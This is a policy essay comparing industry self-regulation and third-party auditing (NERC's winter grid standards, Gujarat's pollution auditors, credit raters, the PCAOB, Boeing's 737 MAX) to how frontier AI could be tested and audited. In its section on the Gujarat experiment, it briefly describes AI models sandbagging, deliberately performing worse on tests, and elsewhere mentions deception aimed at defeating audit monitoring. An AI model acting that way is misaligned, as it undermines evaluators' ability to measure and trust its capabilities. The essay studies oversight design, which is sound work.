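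No experiment can settle how much risk is acceptable. A developer that releases a model sooner earns the revenue, while the harm from misuse can fall on people who never used the model or agreed to the risk. Deciding which firms a rule covers also distributes risk, because a firm outside the rule saves the cost of complying while the public bears the danger it creates. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would keep this decision out of the industry body's hands for another reason. Coverage determines who pays for the rules and who votes on them, so existing members would want to set it to suit themselves.

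Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposes a simpler division. Industry would keep control of standards for how a technology works, such as the protocol that connects AI models to outside tools. Civil society would help write "behavioral" standards for how companies treat everyone else, and governments would oversee the process. The article is mostly about competition, but the same division would suit safety rules if technical questions could be cleanly separated from questions about risks to other people.

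Technical standards often contain decisions that aren't purely technical, as the electric grid's winter rules show. NERC requires power plants to be able to run at a local "extreme cold weather temperature", defined as the cutoff for the coldest 0.2 percent of winter hours since 2000. December to February has about 2,160 hours, so an average winter has roughly four hours at or below that temperature. Those hours cluster in the rare severe winters when people most need heat. Calculating the temperature is a job for engineers, but in writing the definition they also chose 0.2 percent instead of 0.1, which is a decision about how often other people may lose power.

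### How NERC makes a standard

A NERC standard starts with a formal request, which can come from a company, a NERC committee or FERC. An industry committee decides whether to take it up and appoints a drafting team, most of whose members work for utilities. The team's draft then goes out for at least 45 days of public comment.

NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025) describes the vote on a draft standard. Companies and other interested parties join a ballot pool in the first 30 days of the comment period and vote in the last ten days. At least 75 percent of the pool must respond, and the draft needs a two-thirds majority, weighted across ten segments such as transmission owners, generators, and large and small electricity users. If the draft fails, the team revises it and holds another ballot. If it passes, it usually goes through a final ballot and then to NERC's independent board. If the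 board adopts it, FERC either approves it, which makes it binding, or sends it back to NERC.

The weighting is meant to stop any one interest from dominating. A segment gets its full weight only if at least ten of its members vote. If fewer vote, each vote carries a tenth of that weight, so four representatives of household customers would have at most 40 percent of the weight of a full segment of generating companies. Electricity users have the least say, even though they would lose power after a bad decision. NERC reports that their two segments are "chronically undersubscribed", while a large utility can vote in every segment for which it qualifies.

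NERC defends the process by saying that experts raise problems early, so standards are sound when they reach FERC and few are challenged afterwards. But reaching FERC can take years. In November 2020 NERC published a report on a large loss of solar power in California, and it later concluded that its reporting rule would miss such events. The project to fix the rule began in May 2023, and the first draft won 32 percent of the vote, according to NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026). The revised rule reached the board in June 2026 and still needed FERC's approval.

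### Ordering a topic and rewriting a rule

In 2023 FERC ordered NERC to write standards on how solar, wind and battery plants affect the grid, and to deliver them in three batches (FERC, 2026). NERC had to respond, but its drafters chose the wording. The SEC has more power over FINRA's rules. By statute it can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them (quoted in Thomas), so it could strike out an exemption it thought too vague.

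The Federal Power Act lets FERC take action against NERC to enforce its orders, so Thomas understates FERC's power in writing that it cannot impose consequences on NERC for an inadequate response. But FERC cannot write a standard, so remanding a weak one leaves the older rule in force, which may be weaker still. FERC therefore tends to approve the weak standard and order a better one.

A supervisor with the power to edit an industry body's technical rules could, under political pressure, rewrite them for other purposes. Thomas would therefore limit the power to listed subjects and require public comment, stated reasons and court review. The SEC rarely uses its own editing power. Thomas expects the threat of edits, more than edits themselves, to keep an industry body working on its rules, because without pressure it would write one set that met the statute and then stop.

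Hammond (2016), in *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, doubts that supervisors apply much pressure. Agencies defer to the expertise of the industry bodies they oversee, and courts then defer to the agencies, so a rule can become law without close scrutiny from anyone outside the industry. FERC's handling of the winter standards is a good test of this criticism.

### The winter standards

In February 2011, cold weather disabled power plants across Texas and the Southwest, and millions of customers lost electricity. Investigators from FERC and NERC recommended that plant owners prepare for winter, but no federal rule required it. Cold caused another emergency in the south-central states in January 2018. In a survey after that event, a third of plant owners and operators still had no provisions for winter, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards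 EOP-011-3 and EOP-012-1* (2023).

NERC had not yet finished its response to the 2018 event when a much worse storm hit Texas and neighboring states in February 2021. So many plants failed that grid operators had to cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. It was the largest controlled power cut in US history. More than 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died.

FERC approved the first mandatory winter rules that August, and they took effect in April 2023. They required owners to write a cold-weather plan and train staff to use it, but did not require plants to be able to run in the cold. A separate standard, EOP-012, added that requirement and has gone through three versions.

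| | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERC's approval | February 2023 | June 2024 | September 2025 |
| In force | Never, because the second version replaced it | October 2024, but a year later for existing plants' ability to run in extreme cold | October 2025 |
| Duty on existing plants | Be able to run for one hour in extreme cold, or plan a fix | Be able to run in extreme cold, or complete a fix within two to four years | Similar, but plants that freeze must generally complete repairs by the next December |
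| Exemptions | Owners declare a "technical, commercial, or operational" constraint | Owners declare a constraint, which can include unreasonable cost | Owners apply under a fixed list, and NERC or a regional body decides |
| FERC's main objections | Undefined exemptions, a one-hour test, a five-year phase-in | Exemptions that nobody could audit, slow repairs | No rewrite ordered, but NERC must report on the exemptions every two years until 2034 |

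FERC's objection to the one-hour test was as much about how much risk to accept as about how to measure performance. A plant could pass by running for an hour in extreme cold, but the 2021 emergency lasted for days. The one-hour requirement set a low level of protection, though the drafters had presented it as a test procedure.

The argument over cost was more open. The second version let an owner skip a safeguard that was not available "at a reasonable cost consistent with good business practices". The regional grid operators called this too subjective to audit. NERC replied that owners facing very high costs might choose not to run in cold weather, and a group of smaller utilities said that without a cost exemption, plants would have to prepare for winter at any price. FERC's commissioners accepted in *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification*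 (2024) that some costs could be too high. But they wanted the exceptions defined, and wrote that NERC was poorly placed to judge whether a company's economic choices were reasonable.

FERC approved that version anyway because a remand would have let the weaker first version take effect in October 2024. FERC had first criticized the vague exemptions in February 2023, and they remained until October 2025. If FERC had the SEC's powers, it could have replaced the wording itself.

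The third version drops the references to reasonable cost, but an owner can still get an exemption if the work would force a plant to retire early without an acceptable replacement. NERC's regional bodies usually decide whether the claim is valid. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that these decisions would require subjective judgments about a plant's finances. FERC kept the exemption in its *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-3 and Directing Data Collection* (2025) and told NERC to collect data on its use. It also moved the standard's start date earlier so that it would apply before winter.

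FERC supervised more actively than Hammond's account suggests. It found the main weaknesses in each version of the winter standards and set deadlines for fixing them, though it never sent one back.

### Where the delay came from

FERC published its staff's findings on the Texas freeze in November 2021 and approved the third version of the standard 46 months later. NERC's drafting and voting took about 33 of those months, and FERC's reviews took the other 13. But FERC set part of NERC's timetable, allowing it a year to write the second version and nine months to write the third.

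Industry voters resisted both revisions. RTO Insider's *Industry Cool on Revised Winter Weather Standard* reported that more than 56 percent of the weighted vote went against the second version in its first ballot. The third version won only 44.54 percent of the vote, and NERC's board then used a special power to finish it without the voters' approval (NERC, 2025). The board had held this power for more than a decade before first using it, on a standard for solar and wind plants. NERC filed the third version two weeks after FERC's original deadline, and the delay would probably have been much longer if the board had needed the voters' consent.

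The longest delay came before any of these votes. FERC had been able to order a standard on winter preparation since 2005, but it did not do so after the 2011 outages, and NERC relied on voluntary guidance. FERC's reliability powers cover Texas power plants, even though it has little control over wholesale electricity prices in most of the state, so limits on jurisdiction do not explain the delay. Those limits had more effect on what the standards could achieve, because many plants failed in 2021 when their gas supply did, and NERC's standards do not apply to gas wells.

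Texas also left most winter preparation to plant owners after 2011. After the deadly 2021 storm, the legislature passed a law within four months, and the state's utility commission required plants to make basic winter preparations by that December. As a direct regulator, Texas therefore acted faster than NERC after the disaster, but it had been no better at acting on the 2011 warning.

NERC is trying to speed up its process. Its board accepted reforms in February 2026, one of which would replace the large ballot pools with a standing body of around 24 members (Curry, *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development*). Some utilities worry that this would sacrifice quality and breadth for speed. Changes to the voting rules need a two-thirds vote of the industry, so NERC had to ask its voters to give up some of their power. Texas RE, NERC's regional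 body for Texas, listed the ballot for October 16 to 26, 2026.

### Europe's code and its late standards

An opinion article from CEPA, a policy institute, recommends NERC as a model for AI, partly because Republicans and industry might accept it more readily than a new agency. It also concedes that the grid's system took decades to develop. The European Union has tried to produce detailed AI rules much faster, using drafters chosen by public officials.

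The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The law states these duties broadly and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and civil society groups could comment. The experts finished the code in July 2025, two months late but less than a year after they began.

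Developers can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties behind it are compulsory. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission in some other way that it complies. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Even under the code, developers are the first to decide what risk is acceptable. The code lists dangers they must assess, including help with biological weapons, but each developer defines its own risk tiers and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge that explanation. This gives the public more control than a purely private standard would, but officials have to judge each company's reasoning without a common limit to compare it with.

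The EU has had more trouble with its harmonized standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show that they comply with a law. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's private standards bodies to write them for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, by April 2025. The bodies missed the deadline. They had no power to change the law, but their delay was part of the reason the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the legal duties themselves.

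### Shared tests without a settled science

Developers have good reasons to share test specifications, since common tests would save each company from inventing its own and make results easier to compare. MLCommons, an engineering group with many industry members, has published a benchmark that grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers. Most of its grades are based on comparison with other models, so they can help a buyer choose the safer of two chatbots but can't establish that either is safe enough.

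The three specialists who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations object that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Once models reach the top of a benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish them. Test results often come without a statement of their uncertainty, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the model. The specialists would certify a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring instead of a single score. They would also let industry pay for shared test equipment, through a group such as MLCommons, but would use only non-industry money to fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested".

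Neutral funding would remove one conflict of interest, but the definitions would still depend on experts who mostly work for developers or hope to. The science is still immature and statutes are hard to revise, which is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of them. The immature science is also a reason to watch the choice of tests closely, because when several defensible methods give different answers, whoever picks the method can often decide which models pass.

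### A rule on biological weapons

Suppose a standards body had to write a rule on how much help a model may give someone trying to make a biological weapon.

It would first need a way to measure that help. One approach is to compare how well people with and without the model do on harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones. Specialists should design such a study, but they would have to choose what the comparison group may use. If that group has last year's AI models, each new model may seem to add little, even when the total help has grown a great deal over several years. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI avoided this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. An industry body could propose a baseline, but a public authority should approve it because the choice affects how much danger the rule allows.

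The tests would also benefit from secret information about real threats. Under the Council on Foreign Relations proposal, a small group with security clearances would help refine the tests but not write them. A private body could not do this alone, because the government controls the intelligence and the clearances.

The choice of safeguards suits an industry body better. Its engineers could compare ways to block dangerous requests, detect suspicious accounts, give legitimate scientists special access and protect a model from theft, and they could update the list as attackers adapted. But some safeguards, such as account monitoring, work only while the developer controls the model, so requiring account monitoring would in effect forbid the release of open models above the danger threshold. That might be justified, but it would also remove competitors of the companies most likely to lead the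 body, which is one reason antitrust law matters to joint standards.

The hardest part of a standard to set is the acceptable level of risk. Suppose the best estimate is that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 50,000. That averages two deaths a year, and the model might save more lives than that by speeding up vaccine research. But if the estimate could be a hundred times too low, the average could be 200 deaths a year. Biologists can try to narrow the range, but they have no special authority to decide whether the public should accept the risk while the range remains so wide.

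Developers already make this decision for themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with such weapons. A competitor could have taken the same results as grounds to release without them. Company thresholds at the time also relied on words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", which an auditor would find as hard to apply as "reasonable cost" in the winter standard.

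Government agencies can set risk levels in public. In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Engineers still had a great deal of work to do in estimating whether a plant met the goal, but they did not have to decide how much risk the public should tolerate. Congress has not asked any agency to set an equivalent for AI.

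Last, the rule would need to define which companies it covers. Thomas suggests starting with any company that has a model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, but concedes that this measures the scale of training and not what a model can do. A smaller model trained on specialized data could pose a greater biological weapons risk than a larger general one. Thomas would have the supervisor, advised by the industry body, update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capability. Under the reported plan, no agency could order SAFA to include a dangerous model that SAFA's own threshold had left out.

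## Testing and auditing

A rule on biological weapons does little good unless someone can check whether developers follow it. Three kinds of checks can help, and each needs different access.

Testing measures what a model does. A tester might ask the model for help with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous experiment, or try to talk it out of refusing a request. An audit of a company's practices examines how its staff make decisions and guard their systems, for example whether managers followed their own release procedure and who can copy the model's files. Verification establishes whether a particular claim is true, for example that a training run used a stated amount of computing power, or that customers use the same model testers saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for work by outsiders that combines all three.

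A company can do well on one kind of check and badly on another. Developers run many versions of their models, including internal versions with fewer safeguards, so a good test result for the public chatbot is weak evidence about the safety of a developer's riskiest system. The chatbot's safeguards also offer no protection once someone has stolen the model's files.

The value of these checks depends heavily on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who can refuse access. Usually the audited company does all three. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every audit market they knew of, the audited firm hired its own auditor. They ran an experiment to see what would happen if it didn't.

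### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study's category hired a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and smoke. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, then roughly $500, for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

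The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

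Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but the surprise checks found 59 percent over it. Auditors tended to report numbers a little below the limit. About 73 percent of their particle readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of readings from the surprise checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

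Under the new rules that figure fell to about 5 percent. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where they had been assigned at random and paid from the pool. The drop was therefore not just the result of better auditors taking over the work.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate by a third to a half.

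The regulator's penalties help explain why only the worst polluters responded. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent when a plant was at more than ten times the limit. An honest report therefore put a very dirty plant at much greater risk of a severe penalty than a slightly dirty one. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's costs at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, though they left out some of the cleanup costs.

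The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. But the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The study also lasted only two years, and auditors and back-checkers might have learned to collude in a longer one.

### What the experiment can show about AI

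The strongest lesson for AI is that hiring honest auditors is not enough, because the same auditors reported differently when their pay and assignments changed. Many AI evaluators are nonprofits, and philanthropists pay for much of their work, but they still need developers to give them access to the next model. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report could lose that access, just as a Gujarat auditor could lose a client.

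The back-checks would be harder to copy. Two competent teams measuring dust from the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, but competent AI testers can honestly reach different conclusions because the science of measurement is unsettled. If an AI auditor's bonus depended on matching a second tester, the bonus might reward conventional methods over better ones. Back-checks would work best on narrower questions, such as whether an auditor ran the tests it described and whether another team can reproduce the scores.

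Random assignment also needs auditors who can replace each other. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, whereas outside evaluation of frontier AI depends on a handful of specialists, such as Apollo Research on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor must invest heavily in understanding a client, which would suit AI better than a new auditor every year.

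Factories knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters harder on those days. In AI testing, the model itself can distort the result by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse on a test than it could. An auditor who sees only the model's answers may not be able to detect this.

Gujarat's regulator had also cut off utilities at about one plant in ten during the year before the study. The agency was already punishing polluters, and better audits gave it more accurate information. The experiment offers little reason to expect the same improvement where no one acts on the reports.

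### Credit ratings and the companies that buy them

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until around 1970 they sold their ratings mainly to investors. Then they began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and an issuer that disliked one agency's grade could take its business to another. In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 percent of those securities, according to the federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

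Like many banks, the agencies also made the honest mistake of underestimating how far house prices could fall across the whole country at once. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that better isolate the effect of payment. In one, staff who monitored existing ratings at an agency judged bundles of debt more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

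In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain complex securities, a remedy similar to Gujarat's. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and issuers still choose and pay most of their raters. Specialists writing for the Council on Foreign Relations call this arrangement the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

### Accountants who reviewed each other

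Before 2002, large American accounting firms examined one another's quality controls every three years under a system of peer review. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. Deloitte passed Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, within weeks of Enron's collapse in December 2001. A firm that was hard on a competitor could expect the same treatment in return, and a scandal at one firm would raise doubts about all of them.

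Peer review also left Andersen's conflict of interest in place. Brundage and colleagues report that Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen therefore stood to lose both fees if it upset Enron, and it was also auditing some work it had helped design.

Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that inspects audit firms. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Most of its money comes from compulsory fees on public companies, so the audit firms cannot threaten to withhold it. Inspectors visit a firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. They can demand the records behind an audit, and the board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies.

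The inspectors have found far more problems than the peer reviewers did. In 39 percent of the audits they examined in 2024, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 percent in 2023. For the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 percent. Inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, so these rates are probably higher than the rate for all audits. Changes from year to year also partly reflect which audits they chose.

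There is some evidence that the board's inspections improve audits. Some foreign governments kept its inspectors out for years. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that foreign auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not inspect to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls. The countries also differed in other ways, but this comparison is better evidence than a count of deficiencies. Brundage and colleagues, however, note continuing complaints that auditors follow checklists and miss wider problems.

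Inspections can also be corrupted. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and improved the paperwork for them. KPMG had hired people from the board, and one of its sources still worked at the board. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating on internal exams. Gujarat's back-checks depended on the same kind of secrecy, which AI inspections could lose if staff move between developers and evaluators.

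Under the reform, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but directors outside management must make the choice. Three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors at fixed intervals, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

Public control let officials repair a failed private system, but it also lets later officials weaken that repair. The board's position has become less secure. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision after a ruling that it broke budget rules. The board's chair then left at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by about 9 percent and appointed new members in January 2026.

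### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The FAA has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs on its behalf, because it does not have enough engineers to check everything itself. Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing certified 96 percent of the parts for the 737 MAX. The employees who did this work were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them and managed their careers. In an internal survey, 39 percent perceived undue pressure from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

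The most important missing information concerned MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. In an early design, it worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal tail at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and let a single faulty sensor trigger it. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but Boeing did not send an updated safety assessment to the agency's certification engineers. The officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the change either, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

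In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. The safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew of the test but did not report it to the agency.

Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Delegation was only part of the failure. After the first crash, the FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, even though agency analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. In 2020 Congress limited delegation for safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

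A frontier developer that tests its own models is in a position similar to Boeing's. Its staff know the models best, but they may learn of a problem when reporting it would delay a launch. An outside auditor helps only if it can see the raw results and notice when the product has changed since the last test. A government agency that receives the auditor's conclusions also needs staff who can tell whether those conclusions make sense.

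### How deep an AI audit goes

A three-week audit and a three-year audit can both end with "we found no serious problem". To help readers tell them apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors see more information and rely less on trust.

| Level | What auditors can use | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system and some internal documents, usually for a few weeks | Undisclosed systems, or any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
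| AAL-2, moderate | Partial views of the model's workings, samples of test logs and staff interviews, over months | Problems outside the sample, or sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to models and relevant records, with monitoring over several years | Elaborate deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

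Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the third would be very difficult and the fourth not yet feasible. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates.

Under this scheme, an auditor at the lowest level mostly takes the company's word about anything outside the tests. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model being studied is the one in use. Only the third and fourth levels are meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors. Enron deceived its investors, and financial audits have a weak record of finding fraud, which is one reason the scheme separates honest error from deception.

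Most outside assessments at the start of 2026 did not reach even the first level. Evaluators usually had the same access as ordinary customers. Those with early access rarely got it more than a few weeks before launch, and sometimes only days before. They almost never saw training data or detailed records of how the company had built and deployed a model. Developers negotiated each contract privately, could influence what an evaluator published, and often would not promise to keep the test questions out of future training. Most assessments covered a single model at one point in time and largely ignored the company's security, internal systems and decisions.

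A few reviews went deeper. METR read an unredacted Anthropic safety document, so it could tell the public whether the deletions in the published version were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level. Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for groups that carry out such assessments, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits. But they are frank about how little their field had been able to examine.

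Higher levels would cost little by the standards of the industry. If a continuous audit cost $5 million a year, auditing ten developers would cost $50 million. A compulsory levy could raise that amount and pay auditors from a common pool, as in Gujarat. Insurers or large customers could pay instead, since they would lose money if an audit missed a serious danger. Brundage and colleagues did not endorse a particular arrangement because there was little evidence on how well each works, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026 away from developers paying their auditors directly.

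A payment pool would not stop a developer from withholding evidence from an auditor. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists would put multiyear funding and model access into the same agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors can. That works only if the company has already accepted an audit and somebody relies on the result. Europe's code of practice goes a little further by requiring signatories to obtain outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators.

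### What CAISI's agreements allow

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, a statement from the standards institute that houses CAISI, describes access that few private evaluators have. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure what a model could do if an attacker defeated them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

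These agreements provide for tests of models and joint research on security. An audit of the company would also cover its internal decisions and the accuracy of its public statements. A developer that expected a bad result could decline to renew its agreement. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists describe access in general as something companies grant one release at a time, under nondisclosure agreements.

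CAISI had also stopped publishing its research by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Without published results, outsiders cannot check whether the center's informal reporting to the White House affects its findings.

### Secrets and security

Some secrecy is unavoidable. A report that explained exactly how a model had helped with a weapon could help the next attacker, and a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals until the developer fixed the weaknesses. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists point out that FINRA's examinations have never produced a national security secret.

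They propose three levels of disclosure. The public would see an unclassified rating, the developer would receive confidential findings, and people with security clearances would see the details of dangerous capabilities. They want these levels settled before the first classified finding, because officials tend to expand secrecy when nobody has defined its limits. But too little classified work would also be dangerous, since the United States might then learn about a model's abilities from an adversary.

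A private body could produce the ratings and most of the confidential findings. The classified part would need the government, and CAISI's agreements already support that work.

A single body with early access to every developer's models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. The danger depends on what the body holds. A tester can send questions to a model over a secure connection without having a copy of it, so a thief who broke into the tester's office would find results and methods but not the model's files. Deeper audits are riskier because they may require access to those files and to the code that produced them.

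Other industries have ways to limit this risk. During a merger, companies let a small team study a competitor's secrets in an isolated "clean room" and keep that team away from commercial decisions. AI auditors could work the same way on the developer's premises, using computers they cannot take home. The test questions need protection too, because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps each side's secrets from the other during a test, though only on small models not in commercial use.

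Dividing the work among several auditors would reduce what a thief could get from any one of them, but it would also create more organizations to break into, some with weaker security than the developers. For the most sensitive material, it is safer to bring auditors to the model than to collect models in one place, whether the auditor is public or private.

### Whether the government could do the testing

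The main practical argument for private testing is that governments cannot hire enough experts. CAISI's budget supports this. IFP, a think tank in Washington, put CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a temporary federal loan. It estimated that a limited center able to run basic evaluations would need $26 million a year, and a properly equipped one $84 million.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that CAISI could benefit from more resources, FedScoop (2026) reported. In June, NIST (2026) presented a budget plan that would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, slightly more than IFP's figure for a limited center. The same month, a House committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure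 advanced by House Science* (2026).

Britain has shown that a government can do more. As of January 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million (over $80 million) in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues. They put METR at 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research at 15 to 20, so the institute had more technical staff than these two leading private evaluators had employees combined. But it also relies on developers' cooperation, because it has no right of access.

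Brundage and colleagues favor private auditors under public oversight, partly because private organizations can pay staff more and move faster than government. But developers can outbid private evaluators for staff too. Brundage and colleagues argue more convincingly that dividing the work prevents any one institution from controlling all oversight of AI, which matters more when CAISI's staff have been reporting to the White House.

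The government could keep auditors honest by repeating only some of their tests. If auditors examined ten developers four times a year, back-checks at Gujarat's rate of 20 percent would require eight government tests a year. That looks manageable for CAISI, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Getting access would be harder, because Gujarat's back-checkers arrived unannounced, while CAISI needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model.

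## Accrediting the auditors

Repeating some of an auditor's tests can expose poor work, but a bad auditor will stay in business unless someone can disqualify it. The United States has decades of experience deciding whose inspections of hospitals and colleges to accept.

In both systems, a federal agency recognizes an accreditor, and the accreditor inspects and approves hospitals or colleges, which can then receive federal money. An AI auditor would have roughly the same role for developers as the Joint Commission has for hospitals. Whoever accredits AI auditors would act like the Medicare officials who accept the Joint Commission's inspections in place of their own. If SAFA qualifies auditors, it will have the federal agency's role, even though its founders are among the companies the auditors inspect.

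The lessons about choosing and removing inspectors apply fairly directly to AI, but the evidence about results applies less well. Hospitals treat enough patients for researchers to compare death rates, and no similar comparison is possible for AI catastrophes.

### What hospital inspectors missed

For decades Medicare officials had little control over the Joint Commission. The 1965 law that first let its accreditation count for Medicare also barred federal officials from setting higher health and safety standards than the commission's own. Congress lifted that limit in 1972 but left the commission's authority in the statute. CMS could put other accreditors on probation or withdraw their approval, but it could only make recommendations to the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor. Congress ended this special status in 2008.

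The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Medicare* (2004), examined how well the commission had done under that arrangement. Between 2000 and 2002, state inspectors independently inspected 500 hospitals within 60 days of a commission inspection. At 157 of them, they found at least one serious deficiency, meaning a failure to meet one of Medicare's broad conditions, such as infection control or nursing. The commission had missed the problems at 123 of these hospitals. At one in Texas, it had overlooked unlawful handling of drugs and poor supervision of outside nurses. About half of all the deficiencies the commission missed concerned buildings and fire safety.

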